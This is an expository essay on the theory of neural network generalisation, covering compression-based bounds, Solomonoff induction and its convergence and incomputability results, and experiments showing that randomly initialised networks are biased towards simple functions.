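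In published fits, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data, D, falls in proportion to D to the power −0.37. The area then grows like D to the power 0.63, so ten times as much text leaves only about four times as much information in the model. The loss curves of the Pythia models gave an exponent of about 0.5. If the trend continues, the description length per token keeps falling, and the largest terms in the bound fall with it. For the Pythia models, though, this estimate is worse than counting 4 bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues expect it to become better between 20 and 30 billion weights.

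They acknowledge that the argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low". It takes the shape of the loss curve as given. If networks had learned more slowly but reached the same final loss, the estimate would be higher, and the theory does not rule out slower learning.

The choice of code also matters when people describe language models as good compressors. Any model that predicts well can encode data in few bits, but the total depends on whether we count the model itself. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, which adds only 0.12 bits per token when spread over 1.2 trillion tokens. If someone used the same model to compress a single gigabyte of text, the model alone would be more than 17 times as large as the original file. Lotfi and colleagues cite 2023 work by Delétang and others as an example of language models generalising from text to images.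 A compression rate in that kind of test, without the model's size, measures how well the model's predictions carry over to the new data. To give an upper bound on a file's Kolmogorov complexity, the rate must either include the model's size or be prequential, with a network that starts untrained.

### Do real tasks escape the no-free-lunch average?

Goldblum and colleagues instead use networks to measure how complicated the data are. As in MDL, they add the bits needed to describe a trained classifier to the bits needed to encode the labels using its probabilities. Apart from a small overhead, the total is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the inputs. Listing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. A network with an average loss of 0.1 nats per label would encode them in about 7,200 bits, so it compresses the labels if its own description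 takes less than about 159,000 bits.

They compressed trained networks and added the size of the decompression code. The total was well below the size of a direct listing of the labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the non-image tables they tried. By the earlier counting argument, these labels are practically impossible to get from a uniform draw.

Goldblum and colleagues use the same limit to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. Random labels almost certainly have no short description, but a short classifier that predicted them well would provide one. To halve the number of bits needed to encode a million random yes-or-no labels, for example, a classifier must itself contain about 500,000 bits. With enough random data, a classifier of any fixed size can therefore achieve a loss only slightly better than guessing. They take this as support for their claim that the no-free-lunch average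 does not describe real problems, because real problems are compressible.

The theorem and the experiments make a convincing case that real problems are unlike those that make up most of the average. But compressible labels make learning possible without guaranteeing it. The learner's preference also has to suit the data, as with f and g on 19 inputs, and a bound computed after training can't guarantee that the same preference will suit the next problem. Ebtekar and colleagues see the bounds of Dziugaite and Roy and of Lotfi and colleagues as positive signs, but think it is still unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks. If they do, we would still need to explain why the networks don't underfit.

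Goldblum and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that neural networks' biases suit real data in general. For one of these, they arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into small images with one pixel per column, and trained image classifiers on the results. Such classifiers are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels. Those patterns mean nothing in these images, but the classifiers still predicted well, and the compression bounds accounted for most of their performance.

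The second kind of evidence comes from number sequences. The researchers listed short formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest such formula that produces it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave exponentially lower probability to more complex sequences, and its larger versions gave more probability to the simple ones than its smaller versions did. GPT-3 had trained on a great deal of text, so it may have learned this preference. Another test used GPT-2 networks and sequences of ten binary digits, with complexity measured by the length of the shortest pattern that generates the sequence by repetition. Untrained networks, which can't have learned anything, produced simple sequences far more often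 than complex ones, and trained networks had the same preference more strongly. The GPT-2 test is good evidence for a bias towards repetition, which is only one simple kind of pattern.

Finally, Goldblum and colleagues argue that one learner can serve both small and large datasets. GoogLeNet, a fairly small image classifier, does better than the larger ViT-B/16 on the small datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but worse on the much larger ImageNet. The researchers combined the two networks' outputs with an adjustable weight and added a penalty for relying on the larger network. The combination roughly matched the better network in each case. As with the penalised polynomials, though, they supplied the preference for the smaller network themselves. The experiment shows that a flexible learner with a suitable bias can work at both scales, but not that ordinary training would have produced that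 bias.

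## What does Solomonoff induction do, and what is proved about it?

Goldblum and colleagues combined two networks by giving each one an adjustable weight. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence one symbol at a time by combining all possible programs, giving shorter ones larger starting weights. A mixture of three predictors is enough to illustrate most of the theory.

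### Three predictors and four bits

Suppose bits arrive one at a time, and before each one we have to give a probability for 1 and for 0. Three predictors are available:

- Steady always gives 1 a probability of 0.9.
- Coin always gives 1 a probability of 0.5.
- Alternating gives 0.9 to whichever bit differs from the last one, and begins by giving 0.9 to 1.

We assign them prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A *Bayesian mixture* predicts with the weighted average of their probabilities. After each bit, we multiply every predictor's weight by the probability it gave to that bit, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Before the first bit, the mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.225 = 0.8. If the bit is 1, Steady's new weight is 0.45/0.8, or about 0.563. For the sequence 1010, the calculation runs as follows:

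| Bit | Mixture's probability for it | Steady's weight afterwards | Coin's weight afterwards | Alternating's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.563 | 0.156 | 0.281 |
| 0 | 0.388 | 0.145 | 0.202 | 0.653 |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.159 | 0.123 | 0.718 |
| 0 | 0.723 | 0.022 | 0.085 | 0.893 |

The four probabilities in the second column multiply to 0.184. This is also the average of the probabilities that the three predictors give to the whole sequence (0.0081, 0.0625 and 0.6561), using the prior weights. In general, if predictor i has prior weight wᵢ and gives the sequence x a probability of pᵢ(x), the mixture gives it

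ξ(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + ….

No term in this sum is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢpᵢ(x) for each i. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ pᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's total *log loss*, and the first term on the right is predictor i's. The mixture's *regret*, its extra loss compared with predictor i, therefore never exceeds log₂(1/wᵢ). On 1010 the mixture has a loss of 2.44 bits and Alternating has a loss of 0.61, so the regret is 1.84 bits. The limit is 2 bits, however long the sequence is.

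Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this holds for every sequence, with no assumption about its source. Including more predictors raises the regret bound only slightly. With a million equally weighted predictors, the total regret relative to the best one is at most 20 bits.

### From three predictors to all programs

Solomonoff's mixture uses every program for a universal machine. The machine reads its program one bit at a time and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. If we feed it coin tosses instead of a program, the *universal prior* M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x:

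M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

Each program counts only up to the last bit that the machine needs to read in order to print x.

The preference for short programs follows from the coin tosses. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* derives it by treating all program texts of some large length as equally probable. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 bits, for example, 2⁹⁰ begin with any given ten-bit program, so that program has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. A uniform distribution over program texts therefore strongly favours some outputs over others, whereas a learner that starts from a uniform distribution over functions learns nothing, as the no-free-lunch count showed.

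To predict the next bit b after seeing x, we divide M(xb) by M(x). Programs whose output disagrees with x drop out, and the rest keep their relative weights. For instance, after a run of n ones, a program that prints a zero next has to contain the number n in some form. The probability of a zero is therefore about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K is Kolmogorov complexity. One million has a short description, so M gives a zero a higher probability after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are negligible. The *Treatise* defends this odd consequence.

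M can also handle noisy data. A short program can simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, using the later bits of its random input to decide each toss. More generally, let μ be any computable source, meaning that some program calculates the probability μ(x) that its output begins with x. The coin tosses spell out a program that samples from μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)−c), where the constant c depends only on the machine. The remaining tosses then produce x with probability μ(x). So for every x,

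M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)−c) × μ(x).

This property is called *dominance*. It is the inequality from the three-predictor case with 2^(−K(μ)−c) as the weight. Any computable rule for predicting the next bit defines such a μ, because multiplying its predictions together gives the probability of a whole sequence. On every sequence, M's total log loss therefore exceeds that rule's by at most K(μ) + c bits.

If a program of K bits prints the sequence, predicting it with certainty has zero loss, so M's total loss is at most K + c bits. Suppose we always guess the bit to which M gives the higher probability. When we guess wrong, M gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, which adds at least one bit to its loss. We therefore make at most K + c wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states this limit as K, without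 the constant.

### How fast the predictions converge

If the data come from a computable random source μ, we can also ask how close M's probabilities come to the true ones. Solomonoff's convergence theorem limits the squared differences, averaged over sequences from μ and added up over all time:

the sum over t of E[(M's probability of 1 at step t − μ's probability of 1 at step t)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × (K(μ) + c).

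The proof, which Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out, starts from dominance. M's expected regret relative to μ is at most (K(μ) + c) ln 2 nats. This expected regret is a sum with one term per step, the KL distance between μ's probabilities for the next bit and M's. Each such distance is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities of a 1, so the squared differences add up to at most half the regret. (Some papers give a limit twice as large because they add the squared differences for both 0 and 1.)

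If we ignore c, the total for a source with a 1,000-bit description is at most 347, so the expected number of steps at which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 34,700. Poland and Hutter (2005) note in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that the differences need not shrink steadily. The theorem does not identify a step after which the predictions are good.

A finite sum of squares also doesn't guarantee a finite number of mistakes. Suppose someone who knows μ makes a mistake at step n with probability about 1/n², while M's probability of a mistake is about 1/n. The squared differences have a finite sum, yet M would make infinitely many mistakes. Hutter proves that this can't happen. If a predictor that knows μ expects to make E mistakes, M makes at most

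H + √(2EH)

more on average, where H = (K(μ) + c) ln 2 and both predictors guess each bit at random with the probabilities they assign. With a 1,000-bit source and E = 100,000, this is about 12,500 extra mistakes, or 12%. With E = 10 million, it is about 118,000, or 1.2%.

These results assume that the source is computable, which is a substantive assumption about the world. Poland and Hutter say that convergence generally requires the true source to be in the mixture, although a sufficiently close approximation can be enough. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature, as far as he knew, was not under the same computability restrictions as statisticians. The regret bound is easier to defend because it requires only the competing predictors to be computable, and any predictor that people can use is computable.

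### Adding up programs or picking the shortest

M adds up infinitely many programs, whereas Occam's razor suggests using only the shortest. For a finite object, the choice hardly affects the probability. Let m(x) be the probability that a random program prints exactly x and then halts. *Levin's coding theorem*, which *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses, is

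K(x) = −log₂ m(x), up to a constant.

The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large. Surprisingly, all the longer programs together increase m(x) by at most a constant factor.

Suppose x has no obvious short program but about a million programs of 40 bits, which together have a probability of 2⁻²⁰. At most 2²⁰ objects can have a probability that high, since the probabilities add up to at most 1. A computer can run all programs side by side and list each object when its accumulated probability reaches 2⁻²⁰. To identify x, we then need only its place on the list, which takes 20 bits, plus a few bits to state the threshold. So an object with many long programs must also have a short one. (Levin's proof also avoids the cost of stating the threshold.)

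Predictions are more sensitive because they are ratios, and a constant factor can change a ratio completely. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) replaced M(x) with 2^(−Km(x)), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. On computable sequences, the resulting predictions converge to the correct bits, though the value given to the wrong bit may fall slowly. On noisy data they can fail because program lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio for the next bit can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and can't converge to 0.7 for a biased coin. Rescaling the two values to add up to 1 doesn't help, since it allows only values such as 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5. Hutter doesn't claim that the method would fail on real-world data.

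A fairer comparison lets the single program be a model that gives its own probabilities, as in two-part MDL. Poland and Hutter show that picking the model with the shortest total description converges with probability 1 if the true source is among the models. But the limit on the total squared error is exponentially worse than the mixture's. For a source with weight w, it is of the order of 1/w, compared with ln(1/w) for the mixture. If w is 2⁻²⁰, that is roughly a million compared with about 14. They also show that the worse limit is sharp, even when all the models are biased coins.

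A simple case with 1,024 equally weighted predictors suggests why. Each predicts every bit with certainty, and one of them is always right. When a majority vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining predictors are wrong and drop out, so the vote is wrong at most ten times. Someone who follows one predictor until it makes a mistake and then switches to another could make 1,023 mistakes. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* makes the same comparison for learning functions, and likens the mixture to a very large weighted committee. Poland and Hutter advise users of MDL to choose their models and prior carefully, and they count training a neural network with suitable regularisation as an example of picking a single model.

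### Sequences and functions

The bounds in earlier sections mostly concern a function learned from independent examples and then tested on new ones. Solomonoff's theorems don't require independence, but they cover predictions made during learning, with the correct answer revealed after each one.

The *Treatise* turns classification into sequence prediction by writing the inputs and labels in one line, x₁c₁x₂c₂…xₙcₙxₙ₊₁, and predicting what comes next. Taken literally, this requires M to predict the photographs as well as their labels. K(μ) then includes the complexity of whatever produces the photographs, which could be far more complex than the labelling rule. One can instead mix programs that are given each input and predict only its label, and the proof of the regret bound stays the same. Solomonoff treated such problems separately, as operator induction, which learns to map questions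 to answers. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) lists it in his work alongside sequence prediction, set induction and grammar induction.

When the examples are independent, the two kinds of guarantee are closely related. Suppose a yes-or-no function with a 1,000-bit description labels 50,000 examples. Ignoring the constant, the mixture makes at most 1,000 mistakes on them, an average of 2%. If we stop at a randomly chosen point and keep the predictor we have by then, its expected error on a new example is therefore at most 2%. The Occam bound gave about 1.4%, with 95% confidence, for a 1,000-bit function that fits 50,000 examples perfectly. The main difference is that the Occam bound applies to any function with a short description, however someone found it, while the 2% bound applies to a predictor that nobody can run.

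### Why nobody can run it

As with K, we can run all programs in parallel, adding 2^(−length(p)) whenever a program p prints x. The total approaches M(x) from below, but in general we can't tell how close it is.

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963, in a criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the argument, which uses the predictor to build such a sequence one bit at a time. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability above one half, the next bit is 0. Otherwise it is 1. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. But the predictor gives every bit that occurs a probability of at most one half, so its log loss is at least one bit per step and it never converges.

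The sequence can look simple. Against the mixture of Steady, Coin and Alternating, Putnam's construction produces 0000…. The mixture gives the first three zeros probabilities of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.46, and later probabilities get closer to 0.5 as Coin's weight approaches 1. If we added an "always 0" predictor, the new mixture would still be computable, so the construction would produce another sequence on which it fails. M converges on every computable sequence, so its predictions can't be computable. Any version of M with a time limit on its programs is computable, so it fails on some computable sequence.

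Leonid Levin, who gave Solomonoff's idea a rigorous form, included programs that print part of a sequence and then print nothing more. He did so because no program can list exactly the programs that always produce a next bit or a next probability. If one could, the mixture of the listed programs would be computable and would succeed on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. A computer can list all programs if it doesn't have to remove the ones that get stuck.

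M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), because some programs print x and then nothing else. This makes M a *semimeasure*. For example, if M(x) is 0.10, programs that continue with 0 might account for 0.06 and those that continue with 1 for 0.03, leaving 0.01 for programs that print nothing after x. Solomonoff rescaled the predictions so that they sum to 1, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 here, and Hutter's error bounds use this rescaled version.

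M belongs to the class of semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below, and it dominates every other member. Levin thus obtained a class that contains a universal element, which is impossible for the class of computable sources. Approximation from below works for M(x) but not for the predictions, because each prediction is a ratio, M(xb)/M(x), and its estimate may go up or down as the estimates of both quantities rise.

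Sterkenburg proves that no method can approximate the predictions from below. If a method could, we could search for a run of ones after which M gives another 1 a probability above one half, and put a 0 there. Such a run exists because M converges on the sequence of all ones. Repeating this forever would produce a computable sequence on which M gives the wrong bit a probability above one half infinitely often, which contradicts M's convergence on computable sequences.

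M's predictions are therefore only *limit-computable*. A program can print estimates that converge to the right value, but nobody can tell in general when they are close, and a later estimate may be worse than an earlier one. Admitting all limit-computable predictors as competitors doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's argument applies to them too. Sterkenburg also questions what semimeasures achieve if the predictor is incomputable anyway. A plain mixture of all computable sources is also incomputable, but it converges for every computable source without any missing probability.

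### When the machine is a bad choice

M depends on the universal machine, though by the invariance theorem changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter studied the effects of choosing the machine badly. Their main results are about action rather than prediction, and concern AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a universal mixture to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

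For any computable *policy* (a rule for choosing actions), Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture that makes AIXI follow it. They add an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and this environment has 99% of the weight. Departing from the policy then has an expected value of less than 0.01, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It never discovers its mistake, because the added environment doesn't change what it observes while it follows the policy. Leike and Hutter call this mixture a *dogmatic prior*. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself.

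As long as the agent follows the policy, its predictions are the same as the ordinary mixture's. It is wrong only about actions it never tries, so no observation corrects it. In one example, an agent that earns a reward for each correctly predicted bit gets only a third of them right, fewer than it would by guessing, because it expects a bad outcome if it changes its policy. If it maximizes only the next reward, that expectation has no effect and it predicts successfully.

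For pure prediction, the data eventually correct a bad choice of machine, because the bits arrive whatever we predict, but the correction may come too late. Leike and Hutter point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the limit on mistakes doesn't guarantee fewer than m mistakes in the first m predictions. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that universal priors can distribute their probability arbitrarily over sequences of any fixed finite length, which is the same problem we saw with f and g on 19 inputs. Sterkenburg notes that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge on each other, although these can't be computable sequences.

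Ebtekar and colleagues propose a machine with access to all the information the learner already has, such as its files and its own code. A program is then short if it is easy to specify given that information, even if it isn't simple in any absolute sense. They prove that another predictor can do better than Solomonoff induction on this machine only to the extent that the other predictor's code contains additional information about the data.

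## Do untrained networks already favour simple functions?

A universal machine fed coin tosses produces simple outputs far more often than complicated ones. We can run a similar experiment on a neural network by repeatedly drawing all its weights at random and recording which function it computes. The share of draws that produce a function f estimates P(f), the prior over functions from the first section. Nothing is trained, so any preference must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

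Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. In a network that labels photographs, two random draws of the parameters would almost never give the same function, so there would be no repeats to count. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so each function can be written as a string of 128 binary digits, one answer per combination, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and could express almost all of them.

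Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if every function were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), or about 1/(89r), so the most common came up in roughly 1% of draws. This formula has no adjustable constants. If it also holds for functions too rare to appear in the sample, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

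The researchers estimated a string's complexity by counting its Lempel–Ziv pieces forwards and backwards, averaging the two counts and multiplying by log₂ 128 = 7. The alternating string 0101… has three pieces in each direction, so it scores 21. Constant strings score 7 by definition. All the high-probability functions had low scores.

### What the simplicity bound says

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected this because of a general result that Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018, in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. For a network, it says

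P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is a computable estimate of Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the architecture but not on f.

The reason is much the same as for Levin's coding theorem, where a probable output has a short description. A program can, in principle, calculate the probability P(f) of every function f and give the most probable functions the shortest codes, using about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. That program is short because it only has to put weights into the architecture and evaluate the result on every input. So K(f) is at most log₂(1/P(f)) plus the length of that program.

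Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for the practical version of the bound:

- The map from weights to functions must be simple compared with a typical function.
- There must be many more weight settings than functions, so that probabilities can differ.
- There must be many possible functions.
- The map must be nonlinear.
- The map must not mainly produce *pseudorandom* outputs, which only look complicated, like the digits of π.

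They argue that overparameterised networks generally meet the first four, and describe the fifth as perhaps the least understood.

The bound for networks is only an upper limit on a function's probability, so some simple functions can be rare. Levin's theorem is stronger because it also implies that every simple output of a universal machine is probable.

The bound also doesn't show that a network prefers some functions to others. Suppose a "network" has 128 weights and answers yes to the first input if its first weight is positive, yes to the second if its second weight is positive, and so on. The bound holds for this network, which is easy to describe and has many weight settings for each function, yet all 2¹²⁸ functions are equally likely if the weights are drawn symmetrically around zero. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse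 and colleagues, 2019) similarly notes that the bound implies that any bias is towards simplicity, but doesn't explain why a network is biased. It adds that the bound has a rigorous proof only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough.

### From the chance of a lucky fit to a limit on error

The prior also gives a PAC-Bayes bound on test error, through the chance P(S) that random weights fit the whole training set. For yes-or-no labels and a perfect fit, Valle Pérez and colleagues use the version

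−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1),

where ε is the average error of a random network that fits all n examples. If random weights do no better than coin tosses, P(S) is 2⁻ⁿ and the limit on ε is about 50%. The better the prior suits the data, the larger P(S) is and the lower the limit.

The researchers could not measure P(S) for 10,000 images by drawing random weights until some fit, so they approximated the network with a *Gaussian process*, a model whose outputs on any fixed list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. A random network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers become infinitely wide, and its architecture determines the correlations between outputs. P(S) is then the probability that all the outputs have the right sign, which standard methods can approximate. On sets of ten images, where direct sampling is possible, the Gaussian process agreed closely with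 real networks.

They split each dataset's ten classes into two groups of five, trained on 10,000 images and got these results:

| Network | Images | Measured error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, four layers | Handwritten digits | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| Convolutional, four layers | Clothing | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Convolutional, four layers | CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| Plain, one layer | Handwritten digits | 3.1% | 16.9% |
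| Plain, one layer | Clothing | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Plain, one layer | CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 51.8% |

A *convolutional* network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A bound of 13.4% corresponds to a P(S) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is far higher than the probability of getting all 10,000 labels right by tossing coins, about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. When the researchers replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones, the bounds rose along with the measured errors.

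These bounds apply to a network drawn at random from those that fit the training data, and they carry over to a trained network only if training picks functions in roughly the same proportions. They also depend on the size of the random weights. When Valle Pérez and colleagues matched this size to the weights they measured after training, the bounds rose above 50% even for uncorrupted labels. The good bounds are still valid, because trying several sizes and keeping the best adds very little to them, but it is less clear that the prior behind them is the one that matters for trained networks.

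### When the preference is too weak

Networks that generalise may have a preference for simplicity but generalise because of some other property. Testing this requires changing the preference and measuring the effect on test error, which is hard with ReLU networks. If the units have no biases, multiplying every weight by the same positive number rescales the output but doesn't change the classification.

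Mingard and colleagues got round this with *tanh* units, which squash their total into the range from −1 to 1. When the random weights are small, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. When the weights are large, each layer amplifies small differences until two similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Physicists call this the *chaotic regime*. An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), shows mathematically that in the extreme case of infinitely many, infinitely wide layers and ever larger weights, the outputs on different inputs become independent coin tosses, so the prior is uniform and the network can't generalise.

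The main experiment again used functions of seven binary inputs. The network had ten layers of 40 tanh units, and the researchers drew its weights 10⁸ times for each of several standard deviations, σ, from 1 to 8. With σ = 1, the prior was almost the same as for a ReLU network. As σ increased, the preference for simple functions weakened.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64, with 1,000 random starts for each target function. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 8 did much worse than those with σ = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. The networks with σ = 1 most often settled on a function simpler than the target, while those with σ = 8 typically found one more complex than the target. (Multiplying the measured prior by a function's chance of fitting the data predicted the complexity of these trained functions well, though how closely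 training follows the prior in general is a separate question.)

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even at σ = 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. Surprisingly, this preference isn't enough to outweigh the large number of complicated functions.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. This was the result for σ = 1. If the probability is instead proportional to 2^(−0.8K), a 20-bit function is about 10²⁴ times as probable as a 120-bit function. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰ times as many 120-bit functions, so together they are about a million times as probable as all the 20-bit functions.

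A rough calculation shows how the number of examples needed depends on how strongly the prior favours simple functions. Suppose the target has a complexity of 20 bits, the maximum is 128 bits, and each wrong function fits n labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the target outweighs all the wrong functions that still fit after about 27 examples. With 2^(−0.8K) it takes about 45, and with 2^(−0.5K) about 76, which is more than the 64 examples in the experiment. With a uniform prior it takes all 128. These figures are only a guide, because many wrong functions actually agree with the target on most inputs, but they explain why a prior can strongly favour simple functions and still generalise badly.

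Mingard and colleagues also capped the complexity of the functions that could be learned. They used 100 training examples, which left 2²⁸ functions that fit, few enough to enumerate. One learner sampled uniformly from the functions that fit and were no more complex than the cap. They also trained 5,000 networks and discarded those whose function exceeded the cap. When the cap was below the target's complexity, the learners usually couldn't fit the data. Error was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the uniform learner's error grew linearly, as the union bound would suggest, since each extra bit doubles the number of functions and so adds about 0.7 percentage points to the limit on error. The error of the networks with σ = 1 hardly changed, because they rarely learned the complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

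I find this the most persuasive part of the study. The uniform learner has no layers and no gradient descent, yet it generalises once someone sets the right cap on complexity. The network with σ = 1 gets much the same benefit without anyone specifying the target's complexity.

The evidence from images is less direct. Mingard and colleagues trained plain tanh networks with 200-unit layers on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. On both, test error rose with larger initial weights and more layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. They measured complexity by the *critical sample ratio*, the share of images for which a small change to the input changes the predicted label. Untrained networks with larger weights were much more likely to compute complex functions by this measure. When they gave 25% or 50% of the training digits random labels,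 the advantage of the more simplicity-biased networks shrank, as it had for complex targets in the smaller problem.

These results are consistent with the same explanation but don't rule out others. Changing the initial weights changes both the prior and where training starts. The functions are also too large for the researchers to calculate how well each level of complexity fits the data, which they could do with seven inputs. They couldn't make the preference for simplicity much stronger than it is at σ = 1, so the experiment tests only the effect of weakening it.

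### Two cases with proofs

The simplest neural network is a *perceptron*, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues studied perceptrons with n binary inputs, random weights and no added constant. They proved that T, the number of input combinations for which the perceptron outputs 1, is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. This holds for any weight distribution that is symmetric around zero, such as a normal distribution centred on zero.

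With two input bits, one can check this by hand. Suppose the weights have sizes 1 and 2. If both weights are positive, the perceptron answers yes to three of the four possible inputs. If only the larger weight is positive, it answers yes to two, and if only the smaller is positive, it answers yes to one. If both are negative, it never answers yes. These four choices of sign are equally likely, so T, the number of inputs that get a yes, is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

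The same thing happens with any number of inputs. Start with the input that switches on only the negative weights, which has the lowest total. Every other input differs from it by switching some set of weights, and each switch raises the total by the size of that weight. The total is therefore positive exactly when the sizes in the switched set add up to more than the sizes of the negative weights. So T is the number of sets with a larger sum than the set of negative weights, which is that set's place in a ranking of all 2ⁿ sets. Each choice of signs gives a different set, and hence a different T. (Ties have probability zero for the usual distributions.)

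With seven inputs, the function that always outputs no therefore has a probability of 1/128, compared with 2⁻¹²⁸ under a uniform prior. The seven perceptron functions that output yes for exactly one combination of inputs have a combined probability of 1/128. Far more functions output yes about half the time, so on average each of them has a much lower probability. Unlike the bound of Dingle and colleagues, this result proves that a preference exists. In the same 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens the preference for functions that output mostly yes or mostly no.

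The other proof concerns wide networks and functions that a narrow network could compute. Suppose a network has 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one output and no added constants. It has 1,101,000 weights, each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose also that a network with only ten units in each hidden layer could label all the training data correctly. The wide network computes the same function if ten units in each hidden layer copy the narrow network, and those units and the output give zero weight to all other hidden units. This fixes the 12,000 incoming weights of those units and the output. The other 1,089,000 weights can take any values without affecting the output.

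P(S) is therefore at least 3^−12,000. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula above limits the average error of a random network that fits the data to about 23%, whereas a code that listed every weight would give no useful limit. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo et al., 2024) proves results of this kind. The extra weights do little harm because most of them can vary freely. But the argument assumes that a narrow network fits the data, which is a claim about the data rather than the network.

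### Are these simple functions just nearly constant ones?

The perceptron theorem raises the possibility that random networks prefer only lopsided functions, which give nearly all inputs the same answer, and not simple functions in general. A random perceptron with seven inputs gives the same answer to at least 116 of the 128 possible input strings about 20% of the time, while for a uniformly chosen function the chance is below 10⁻²¹. Nearly constant functions also have low Lempel–Ziv scores, so a preference for them could look like a general preference for simplicity in the experiments.

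The choice of targets adds to this worry. Mingard and colleagues note in the 2023 version that their method of generating targets for the main experiment heavily favours simple functions that are also lopsided. If a target outputs yes for only six of the 128 inputs, a learner that always outputs no has an error of about 5%, so doing well on such a target requires little more than a preference for constant functions.

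Other tests suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Valle Pérez and colleagues used targets with equal numbers of yes and no outputs, so a constant answer would be right only half the time. The networks still made more errors on targets with higher Lempel–Ziv scores. Random networks also produced the alternating pattern 0101… much more often than they produced the average balanced function. With five input bits, a tanh network with σ = 1 could learn the balanced pattern 0011, repeated eight times, from half of the 32 possible inputs.

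A similar pattern shows the limits of the complexity measure. The string 1001, repeated eight times, has exactly the same Lempel–Ziv score as 0011 repeated eight times. But it never appeared in 10⁸ random draws, and the network didn't generalise well when it was the target. In terms of the inputs, the first pattern copies one of them, while the second checks whether two of them are equal. Lempel–Ziv sees two short repeating strings and can't tell the difference. This doesn't contradict the simplicity bound, since the bound is only an upper limit. It does mean that a low score is not enough to make a function probable. (With seven inputs and 100 training examples, the network did learn the 1001 pattern.)

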